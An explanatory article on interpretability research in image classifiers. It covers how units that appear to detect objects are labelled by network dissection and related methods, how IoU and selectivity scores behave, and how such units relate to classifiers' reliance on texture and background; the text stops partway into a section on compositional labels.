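# Object-detector units in vision networks that decide by texture or background

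## What are the two findings that seem to conflict?

In an image-recognition network, an object-detector unit is a single component whose activity rises where one kind of object, such as a lamp or a dog, appears in the picture. Since 2014, researchers have reported such units in image classifiers, which are programs that give a photograph a label from a fixed list. Since 2018, other researchers have reported that the same kinds of classifier often label images by an object's surface pattern or the scenery around it. These findings seem to conflict because one would expect a network with a working dog detector to label dogs by detecting dogs.

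### From pixels to a label

A classifier of this kind is a chain of layers. The first layer computes a set of numbers from the pixel values, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces one score for each label. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer has many small filters. Each filter slides across the previous layer's output and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at every position. Negative sums are usually set to zero. A filter and all the values it produces count as one unit. In layers without a spatial layout, a unit is a single neuron.

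A unit's activation map for an image is a grid with one value for each position. Laid over the photograph, the map shows where the unit was active, or "fired". In late layers the grid is coarse, perhaps fourteen cells on a side, and each cell depends on a large part of the image. A unit whose map is high over the lampshade and near zero over the bed and the wall is a candidate lamp unit.

The last step is the readout, a linear layer that turns unit activations into class scores by a weighted sum. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write it out for a network whose readout sits directly on the last convolutional layer. Adding up unit k's activation map over all positions gives one number, F(k). The score of class c is then

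S(c) = w(1,c) · F(1) + w(2,c) · F(2) + … + w(n,c) · F(n)

where w(k,c) is the weight that links unit k to class c. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. A large positive weight means that activity in the unit pushes the answer towards that class. If the weight is close to zero, the unit can fire as strongly as it likes and the score hardly moves. Many older networks have a few more layers between the convolutional maps and the readout, so in those nobody can read a convolutional unit's influence off a single weight.

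Training sets all these weights. For each training photograph, the procedure compares the network's answer with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct label more likely. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to, and the procedure doesn't restrict which cues the network can use. Any feature of the photographs that helps raise the correct label's score tends to gain weight.

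### The cues in a photograph

Texture is a repeated local surface pattern that remains when the object's outline is gone. For example, a palm-sized piece cut from a photograph of a brick wall still shows brick. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) define texture statistically, as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. They accept the odd consequence that one bottle is an object but many bottles side by side are a texture.

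*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes global shape, the outline of the whole object, from local shape, the contours of its parts. A teapot's shadow on a wall has the teapot's global shape, while the curve of the spout is local shape. Cutting a photograph of the teapot into squares and shuffling them destroys the outline, but the spout may well stay intact inside one of the squares.

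Background is everything in the image outside the labelled object. In an image labelled "kettle", it includes the worktop and the tiles. The term suits object labels better than scene labels such as "kitchen", because the tiles are part of the kitchen.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. For example, someone who recognises a neighbour only by his red winter coat will fail to recognise him once the weather warms and he stops wearing it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to the decision rule instead of the cue, and defines a shortcut as a rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Texture is a borderline case. Fur is part of a dog, unlike the lawn it stands on, so a classifier that relies only on fur uses a real property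 of dogs but ignores most of the others.

### Units for objects, answers by texture and scenery

The earlier finding is that some units come to detect particular objects without anyone assigning them to do so. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to name scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries, then asked paid workers what the image regions that most excited each unit had in common. For many late units the answer was an object, such as a lamp, a building or a person, although the training labels named only scenes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming in *Network Dissection*, and they show a bicycle-wheel unit from an object classifier next to a lamp unit from a scene classifier. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an airplane unit in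 a later scene classifier whose labels mentioned only places, such as airfields and hangars. Dog units are a weaker example, because object classifiers usually learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs whose many animal classes include dogs. The 2014 paper noted that object units in such a network tend to follow those classes.

From 2018 on, tests with altered or unfamiliar images suggested instead that classifiers rely on texture or background. Geirhos and colleagues made an image with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. A standard classifier labeled it "elephant", while people still see a cat. Images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another are called cue-conflict images. In the same year, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) found that classifiers of wildlife photographs did much worse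 on the same species at new camera locations. The 2020 article on shortcuts grouped both kinds of failure together, and its stock example is a network that uses grass to recognize cows. The texture finding remains in dispute because Burgert and colleagues find that such networks depend mainly on local shape, though less heavily with newer training methods.

The 2017 survey of units and the 2018 texture tests both covered AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, three standard designs of the time, in versions trained on ImageNet. Their findings seem to conflict because of an assumption that many people held before 2018, which Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the network recognises a car from the combination of those parts. Visualisations in which late units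 picked out parts of objects counted as evidence for it. So a unit that detects wheels looked like part of how the network recognises cars, while a classifier that labels a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" seemed to refute the hypothesis.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, side in *Zoom In* with the view that units are meaningful. They attribute part of the disagreement to vocabulary. They write that people have no clear way to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector".

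### Correspondence, grounds and use

The claim that a network "has a dog detector" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Calling a unit a dog detector can mean that its activation map is high where a dog is and low elsewhere. This kind of match is called correspondence, and unit dissection measures only this. Unit dissection is any method that labels a unit by comparing where or when the unit is active with where or when a named concept is present. A unit labeled as an object or a part in this way is called an object unit. The label is the best match among the available concepts, but it may still be a poor match.

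It can also mean that the unit fires because of the dogs themselves. That is a claim about grounds, meaning what in the image makes the unit fire. A unit could match dogs very well because it responds to the layout of a muzzle and two eyes, or to fur, or to lawns, if the dogs in the test photographs mostly stand on lawns. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a unit for which a computer-generated image, made to excite it, looked like the top of a dog's head, eyes included. A more varied set of generated images included some without eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. A real photograph of a spoon also activated the unit, because the spoon was close enough to dog fur in texture and colour.

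It can also mean that the network uses this unit to label dogs, so that the class decision depends on the unit's activity. Observing the unit alone cannot settle this. In 2020, Bau and colleagues asked whether a unit that activates on trees has a causal role or only reflects a spurious correlation. Their test is ablation, in which the experimenter sets the unit's output to zero, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and measures how the network's answers change.

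Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions about brains. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that an internal state can hold task-relevant information in a form that later stages could easily read, and still go unused. They also note that if correlation is the only test, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges can count as representing an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a piece of texture, and plausibly all of them at once. For language-processing networks, Harding (2023) proposed separate criteria, restated in *Representation in large language models* (2025), that the activations must carry information about a feature and that the system must use that information to perform its task.

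*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact version. Let s be the feature of interest (whether a cow is present), n some other feature (whether grass is present), and r the unit's response. The mutual information I(s; r) measures how much knowing either s or r reduces uncertainty about the other. Correspondence roughly means that I(s; r) is large, both as a share of all the uncertainty about s and as a share of all the variation in r. Grounds require conditional quantities. I(s; r | n) measures how much information the response carries about cows when grass is held fixed, and I(n; r | s) measures how much it carries about grass when cows are held fixed. A unit that responds to cows and is unaffected by grass has a high I(s; r | n) and an I(n; r | s) of zero.

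Their example is a brain response to ripe apples, tested only with a variety that turns red as it ripens. The response may be to redness, and the experiment could not reveal this. The same problem arises with a set of photographs in which neither cows nor grass appear without the other. Fixing the grass then fixes the cow as well, so both conditional quantities are zero for every possible unit, and more photographs of the same kind do not help. These quantities also do not measure use. "Use implies causality", as Pohl and colleagues put it, and the strongest evidence for it comes from interfering with r and observing what happens downstream.

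### A cow on a beach

Beery and colleagues open their paper with photographs of cows and the labels that a commercial tagging service returned for them. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass". For one on a beach, they included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another photograph of cows by the water, they included "mammal" but not "cow". These examples were illustrations and not part of the experiment, and labels alone do not show which units inside the service were active.

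Suppose a classifier has a cow unit whose activation map is equally high over a cow in a pasture and a cow on a beach. The activation matches the cow's location in both photographs. The beach photograph rules out grass as the cause, since it contains none, but it doesn't show whether the unit responds to the animal's outline, the shape of its muzzle or its hide. Telling these apart would take stranger photographs, such as one of a plain concrete statue of a cow on the sand with a cowhide rug spread out next to it.

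How a network uses its cow unit is just as open, as a toy readout with invented numbers shows. Suppose the cow unit's summed activation is 4 in both photographs. A grass unit gives 5 in the pasture and 0 on the beach, and a sand unit gives 0 in the pasture and 5 on the beach. Networks A and B have identical units and differ only in their readout. In A, the score for "cow" is 1 times the cow unit plus 3 times the grass unit. In B, it is 4 times the cow unit alone. In both, the score for "seashore" is 2 times the sand unit. Both networks answer "cow" in the pasture, with scores of 19 and 16 against 0. On the beach, A answers "seashore" by 10 to 4, while B still answers "cow" by 16 to 10.

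| | Score for "cow" | Score for "seashore" | Answer | Answer after ablation of the cow unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | 10 | seashore | seashore |
| Network B | 16 | 10 | cow | seashore |

Unit dissection would give the cow unit the same label and scores in both networks, because it compares activation maps with photographs and does not examine the readout. Ablating the unit doesn't change A's answer in the pasture or on the beach, but B's correct answer on the beach depends entirely on it. That correct answer still doesn't show which features of the cow B's unit responds to. If the unit responds to hide, B will label the rug on the sand a cow, while A will get the rug right for the wrong reason.

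## How does unit dissection find object detectors?

The cow unit in the toy example was already labeled. A layer in a trained network has hundreds or thousands of unlabeled units, so someone has to work out which ones, if any, respond to cows.

### Labelling by hand

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues paid people to identify object detectors in a scene classifier. The classifier used the AlexNet design and had learned from 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place. The researchers first measured how much of a photograph each unit depends on. A unit in the last convolutional stage can receive input from a square 195 pixels wide. To find the part that affects the unit most, they took the images that excited it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different 11-by-11-pixel patch in every copy. They then recorded how much the activation changed. The region that mattered was about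 72 pixels wide on average, closer to the size of a lamp in a bedroom photograph than to the size of the bedroom.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then saw the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly. They named the regions' common theme, crossed out any regions that didn't fit it, and classified the theme as a colour, a texture, a surface, a part, an object or a scene. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the regions fitted the theme, and the analysis of themes included only those units. Of the 256 units in the last stage, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a particular type. Another 115 did not detect objects.

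Zhou and colleagues also asked why detectors had emerged for these objects and not others. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it is the most informative object for recognising a scene category. So training apparently built detectors for the objects that help identify the scene. This is weak evidence that the network uses those detectors, though only an intervention such as ablation could test it.

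The sixty images that activate a unit most strongly show little about how it responds to other images. Hand labelling was also too slow for the much larger networks that soon followed.

### Scoring a unit against every concept

Network Dissection, the 2017 method, replaces the workers' judgement with a computation. It needs photographs in which people have already marked where each concept is. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden, which has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

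For a unit k, Bau and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run every image x through the network and store the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the values from all the maps and find the threshold T that only the top 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its photograph, filling in the new values by interpolation between neighbouring cells.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. This active region is M(k,x).
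5. For every concept c, compare the active region with L(c,x), the region that people marked as c, and compute the intersection over union.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and drop the label unless that IoU is above 4%.

The formula for step 5 is

IoU(k,c) = Σ |M(k,x) ∩ L(c,x)| / Σ |M(k,x) ∪ L(c,x)|

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over the images. The numerator is the area that the two regions share, and the denominator is the area that either covers. Because the summing comes before the division, each pair of unit and concept gets one score for the whole collection. The sums skip images that have no label of the same kind as c, so that a texture score doesn't suffer from photographs in which nobody marked textures.

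A different threshold from 4% would change how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stays the same.

### What a score of 9% means

Suppose the images contain 1,000,000 pixels in total and the threshold is 1%, as in the 2020 version of the method, so the unit is active on 10,000 pixels. If the concept covers 20,000 pixels and the two regions share 2,500, together they cover 10,000 + 20,000 − 2,500 = 27,500 pixels. The IoU is 2,500 / 27,500, or 9.1%. This is well above the 4% cutoff, even though three quarters of the unit's active pixels lie off the object.

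A score of 9.1% looks dreadful on a scale that runs to 100%, but this unit could never have reached 100%. Even if all 10,000 active pixels lay on the object, the union would still be the concept's 20,000 pixels, and the IoU would be 50%. In general, the highest reachable IoU is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger. The threshold fixes the unit's active area in advance, so the cap depends on how common the concept is:

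| Pixels the concept covers, out of 1,000,000 | Highest IoU with a 1% threshold | Highest IoU with a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 250,000 | 4% | 2% |

A unit that fires only on a concept as widespread as the one in the last row would still fail the 4% test. A low score may therefore come from a poor unit or from a mismatch between the area where the unit fires and the area the concept covers, which makes scores for different concepts hard to compare.

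The test is lenient in the other direction. If the 10,000 active pixels were scattered at random, about 200 would land on the 20,000-pixel concept, for an IoU of 0.7%. To pass 4%, the unit needs about 1,154 shared pixels, which is well above chance but still allows up to 88% of its active area to fall outside the concept. Later critics made this point in terms of signal detection, and others tried compound labels that join several concepts.

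The threshold also affects which label a unit gets. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the method. With a stricter threshold, some objects dropped out, and with a looser one, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown". Each unit's two labels accurately describe it at different levels of activity. A method that keeps only the top 0.5% of values tends to give the more specific one.

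### Object units by layer and by network

To check the computed labels against human judgement, Zhou and colleagues returned to the hand-written descriptions from 2014 and asked new raters whether each one was valid. The units that passed, in an AlexNet trained on scenes, divide up like this:

| Layer | Units with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
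| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colour and texture units dominate the first two layers, and object units dominate from the third onward. The last layer still has 23 texture units, alongside 114 object units.

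Other raters then judged the computed labels for these units. In the last layer, they found 71% of the computed labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. The gap was much wider for texture units (39% against 96%) than for object units (75% against 90%). Sometimes the human and computed labels differed on what kind of thing a unit responds to. People called one fourth-layer unit a window detector, but its best IoU was with the texture "chequered".

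Counts by IoU allow a comparison between networks. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give these for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of ResNet, a much deeper design with a wider last layer:

| Network | Trained to name | Object units | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | objects (ImageNet) | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | scenes (Places) | 81 | 40 |
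| ResNet | objects (ImageNet) | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | scenes (Places) | 774 | 84 |

Training on scenes produces detectors for more distinct objects in both designs, as expected if scenes consist of objects. In ResNet, however, training on objects produces more object units in total, and their most common label is dog. Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts of every kind and found the most in ResNet, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet's lead may be partly due to its size, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the count might favour large networks.

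Whether object units appear depends more on the training task than on the network's design. Bau and colleagues also dissected AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or by adding colour to grey photographs. These networks had many texture units and few object units. The colouring network, which received only grey images as input, had almost no colour units.

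Comparing a unit's labels before and after retraining can hint at what it responds to. Zhou and colleagues did this with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which they trained further on scenes. Of 256 units, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. The old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47 of the changed units, in texture for 31, in colour for 18 and in type of object for 13. For the other 8, there was no clear resemblance. One unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls. It was probably responding to something simpler than a dog from the start, though we can't be sure from the labels alone.

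A GoogLeNet unit raises the same suspicion without any retraining. Bau and colleagues list its IoU as 14.4% on their project page, which makes it one of the network's two best airplane units. It responds most strongly to jets and white ellipsoids.

### Mixing the units

These labels would mean little if any random combination of units could get one as easily. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found no difference in interpretability between single units in late layers and random mixtures of those units. To test this, Bau and colleagues treated the 256 activations at one position as a point in a space with one axis per unit, then rotated the axes randomly.

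The case of two units shows what this does. Let l be the activation of a lamp unit and d that of a dog unit. A rotation by 45 degrees (with one axis flipped) replaces them with

u = (l + d) / √2 and v = (l − d) / √2

The new unit u fires on both lamps and dogs, so it matches neither concept well. The next layer can still recover the lamp signal as (u + v) / √2 and the dog signal as (u − v) / √2, so no information is lost. The full test mixes 256 units at once in the same way.

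After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer distinct labelled concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A matching change to the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, leaving the network's answers the same. To check whether a network can also learn to use rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained the later ones from scratch. Accuracy on scenes was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

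The result partly supports the labels, because single units match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures of units do. It also shows that a network can contain the same information, and classify just as well, with hardly any units that a person could name. Ordinary training choices can also reduce the number of nameable units without lowering accuracy. A version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, had far fewer labelled units than the standard version but classified slightly better (50.5% against 50.0%). The number of object units is therefore a poor guide to how well a network recognises objects.

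Rotation also showed that judging units by their top images can be misleading. The best random mixture for heads looked like a highly consistent detector in its top images, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than the best single unit's.

### The 2020 version and the airplane unit

For their 2020 study of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene, Bau and colleagues changed the threshold to the top 1% of values. They also replaced hand-marked regions with regions for 1,825 concepts from a segmentation model, a separate network trained to outline things in photographs. This lets the method use images that nobody has annotated, but the model's outlines are rough, so a unit's score measures agreement between two imperfect outlines. The segmentation model's mean IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials.

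The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, so the number of object classes rises sharply over the last convolutional layers while the number of parts levels off. Some of the "parts" are artificial, because the list of concepts includes the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object.

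Unit 150, the airplane unit, has an IoU of 9.0% with airplanes in scene photographs, almost the same as in the worked example. Bau and colleagues then tested it as an airplane classifier on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. They counted a photograph as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's activation map exceeded 23.4. This rule separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, airliners and warplanes, from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes correctly accepted and the share of other images correctly rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

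The two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. A unit that fires only on tail fins would cover little of each airplane and get a low IoU, yet could still be an excellent sign that an airplane is present. The ImageNet test doesn't check where in the photograph the peak lies, so a response to the runway would also count as a success.

### Labels in free text

Every version so far depends on its list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit for "the corner of a room" gets no label because Broden has no such concept. A unit for the legs of wooden stools may also get no label, because it covers too little of the concept "chair".

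CLIP-Dissect, a method by Oikarinen and Weng, replaces the marked regions with CLIP. This is a model trained on captioned images from the internet, and it turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting phrase get similar lists. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, set out the steps. CLIP first scores how well every word in a long list fits every image in a collection. The experimenter then runs the same images through the network under study and notes the set B(k) of images that activate unit k most. The label is the word c with the highest value of

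score(c,k) = log E[p(c | B(k))] − λ · log p(c)

The first term is high when the word fits the unit's top images. The second term penalizes words that fit nearly any image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

CLIP-Dissect works with any collection of images and a word list of any length. However, it compares whole images and ignores where in the image the unit fired. A unit that fires on the grass under cows has top images full of cows, so CLIP-Dissect can label it "cow". Network Dissection would at least show that the active region lay beside the animal.

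CLIP-Dissect also works on vision transformers because it doesn't need activation maps. Transformers cut an image into square patches and combine information from all of them at every layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units in the 12 layers of four such models, using 20,000 common English words and 113,305 images. Although the design would allow object units in the first layer, colours dominated there, with 19 units labelled "green" in one model. Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals in the late ones, which is much the same order as in AlexNet.

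It is less clear how many of these labels are right. In each layer, the study kept the units that scored above that layer's average, which leaves roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units whether the labels are good or bad. Dorszewski and colleagues cite a user study by Oikarinen and Weng in which about 55–80% of descriptions fitted and 20–30% of units had no simple label.

Newer methods let a language model write the label. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten ImageNet class names, five that suit the unit best and five picked at random. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then proposes a general term for the three highest-scoring concepts. For one unit, the search went from "pool table" to "weightlifting",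 which activated the unit more strongly.

The generated pictures let the experimenter test concepts that no existing collection contains. But they don't isolate the concept, because a realistic picture of weightlifting will usually include a gym.

On two vision transformers, the probability that a picture of the labelled concept activated a unit more than a control picture was 0.94 for LINE's labels, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect's. The benchmark uses generated pictures, which favours a method that, like LINE, searches with them. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report a harder measure, the correlation across images between a unit's activation and how well its label fits the image according to another CLIP-type model. For LINE it averaged about 0.03 on both transformers, and no method exceeded about 0.08 on any network. Rare concepts will always correlate weakly over a broad collection,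 but the labels evidently predict little of what these units do on most images.

### Directions instead of units

In the rotation test, units did better than random directions, but carefully chosen directions might do better still. This possibility matters most for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts and so can't be accurately described by one label, however long the list of words is.

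A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that searches for such directions. The classifier itself stays unchanged. Let h be the activations of a layer at one position, say 768 numbers. The autoencoder first computes a much longer list z(1), …, z(m), perhaps several thousand numbers, each a weighted sum of the values in h with negative results set to zero. From these it rebuilds h:

h′ = b + z(1) · d(1) + z(2) · d(2) + … + z(m) · d(m)

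Each d(i) is a learned direction, a fixed pattern across all 768 units, and b is a constant offset. In the standard version, training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

|h − h′|² + λ · (z(1) + z(2) + … + z(m))

The first part of the formula penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the z values at each position are zero. If a unit fires on both dog muzzles and car wheels, the autoencoder may rebuild its activity from two directions, one active at muzzles and the other at wheels. The values of a single z(i) across an image form an activation map, which an experimenter can label with any of the methods above. But neither part involves the classifier's output, so a direction can be easy to name and still have no effect on the decision.

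Researchers first used these autoencoders widely on language models and have recently applied them to CLIP's image network. *Sparse CLIP* (January 2026) argues that most of them use only the image side and so lose CLIP's link between images and text. The paper instead builds sparsity into CLIP's training, and the resulting features remain interpretable without a large loss of performance.

A related method has had less success on ordinary vision transformers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes a decomposition that takes the amount of each named concept from language and learns only the directions. Applied to a transformer's patches, it rebuilt the activations well, with an accuracy score of 0.98, but its score for deleting concepts was only 0.02. The concept maps also spread over the image instead of concentrating on parts of objects. These transformers take their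 answer from a summary token, a list of numbers that belongs to no patch, so the patches may be the wrong place to look for the concepts behind a decision.

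## How well do labelled units detect their objects?

Bau and colleagues tested one airplane unit as a classifier of whole photographs. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on about 5,200 hidden units of AlexNet and concluded that none of these units is an object detector.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues ran ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it labelled correctly. This favours the units, because it leaves out the photographs that the network mislabelled. They tested units in the last convolutional layer and in fc6 and fc7, the two layers between it and the readout. Units in fc6 and fc7 have no activation map, so each gives a single number per photograph.

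At a high threshold, unit 1199 of fc6 is precise but misses most Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarchs. Its precision, the share of photographs above a threshold that belong to the class, is therefore 0.98, and the 2014 hand-labelling study accepted units at 0.75. But those 59 are fewer than 5% of the collection's 1,241 photographs of Monarchs. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range of activity, and 72 do not activate it at all.

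Another common measure, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), compares averages:

CCMAS = (μ(A) − μ(not A)) / (μ(A) + μ(not A))

Here μ(A) is the unit's mean activation on photographs of class A, and μ(not A) is its mean activation on all the others. Unit 1199 scores 0.92. Many units don't activate on a large share of photographs, which makes μ(not A) very small and a high score easy to get. A unit that activated for one photograph of a class and for nothing else would get the maximum score of 1. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

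The strictest test was whether every photograph of some class activates the unit more strongly than every other photograph does. No unit passed. The closest in AlexNet was an fc7 unit, also for Monarchs, but only 8% of the Monarch photographs activated it more strongly than every photograph from the other classes. Bowers and colleagues had earlier found units that were perfectly selective for single letters or words in small recurrent networks that had to keep several words in memory at once.

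This is a harsh standard, since a single photograph labelled "daisy" with a Monarch on the flower could ruin a unit's score. But Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the photographs above the threshold to be wrong, so a few photographs like this are probably not the main reason for the low scores.

### Rare classes and false alarms

In the paper, over 99% of the photographs that activate AlexNet's best unit above its best threshold are false alarms, in large part because so few of the photographs show Monarchs.

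Gale and colleagues chose each unit's threshold to maximise its informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false-positive rate

Recall is the share of the class's photographs that activate the unit above the threshold. Specificity is the share of all other photographs that fall below it, and the false-positive rate is the share that fall above it. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A perfect unit has an informedness of 1, and a unit unrelated to the class has 0. The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. The best AlexNet unit, again for Monarchs, reached 0.91.

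Because recall can't exceed 1, an informedness of 0.91 means that the false-positive rate is at most 9%. But Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the collection, so at a 9% rate, about 64,800 photographs without Monarchs would be above the unit's threshold. Even if all 1,241 Monarchs were above it too, 98% of the photographs above the threshold would be false alarms.

The same thing happens to any imperfect detector of a rare object. Suppose a unit has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 4%, for an informedness of 0.91, and only the rarity of the object changes:

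| Share of photographs that show the object | Share of photographs above the threshold that don't |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.17% | 96% |

Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. They define it as the share of photographs outside the unit's class that lie above the threshold, which is at most 9% for this unit. In their results, it means the share of photographs above the threshold that are not Monarchs, which they report as "over 99%". A reader who applied the definition to that figure would think the unit responds to nearly every photograph. The figure is also slightly higher than an informedness of 0.91 allows, but even at 98% the unit would be a poor Monarch detector.

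These units would be unreliable on their own, but a network can combine evidence from several. The odds that a photograph shows a Monarch start at 1 to 580. If the unit in the table fires, they rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.04, or about 24. One such unit therefore brings the odds to about 1 to 24, two bring them to roughly even, and three bring them to about 23 to 1. This calculation makes the optimistic assumption that the units make their mistakes independently. Three units that all respond to orange patches with black lines would be wrong about the same photographs.

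Gale and colleagues accept that it is partly a matter of terminology how selective a unit must be to count as a detector. They describe unit 1199 as responding to unknown features that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes. Looking only at the 60 photographs that activate the unit most would have led to a much stronger claim.

### Bus units and the buses in other photographs

AlexNet was already an old design in 2020, so Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 came from the three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). These are five of the 49 units, including those with the highest IoU in each network:

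| Network and training | IoU with buses | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, others | Buses among the top 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 58 |

On average, every unit is more active for buses than for other photographs. A random set of 100 photographs would contain an average of 0.3 buses, so 45 in a unit's top 100 is about 150 times the chance level. But no unit had more than 58 buses in its top 100, and the unit with the highest bus IoU in the object-trained GoogLeNet had none.

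A natural defence of Network Dissection is that it doesn't test whether units can classify photographs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares how 19 studies score labels, and Network Dissection is among the few that score pixels instead of whole images. An ImageNet photograph has one class label, whatever else is in it. If a unit fires on a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light", dissection would count this as a hit and Gale and colleagues would count it as a false alarm. ImageNet also has separate labels for similar vehicles, so if a bus unit also responds to trams, those responses count as errors.

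This explains some of the gap, but the IoU scores also show that units often respond outside their labelled objects. If buses cover as many pixels in the collection as the unit's active region does, an IoU of 0.15 means that only 26% of that active region lies on buses. Stray buses are also unlikely to explain why the unit's top 100 includes no photographs from the bus classes. That unit probably responds more strongly to something else, which may be less common in the images used for dissection. The defence doesn't apply to the Monarch units either, because they have no activation maps for dissection to score.

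### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

Some of the misses may be due to the label. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) let a label combine several concepts. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a smaller ResNet, trained on scenes. With 1,105 concepts, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the search starts from single concepts and keeps the ten labels with the best IoU. It then extends each label by one concept with AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this to build labels of up to ten concepts.

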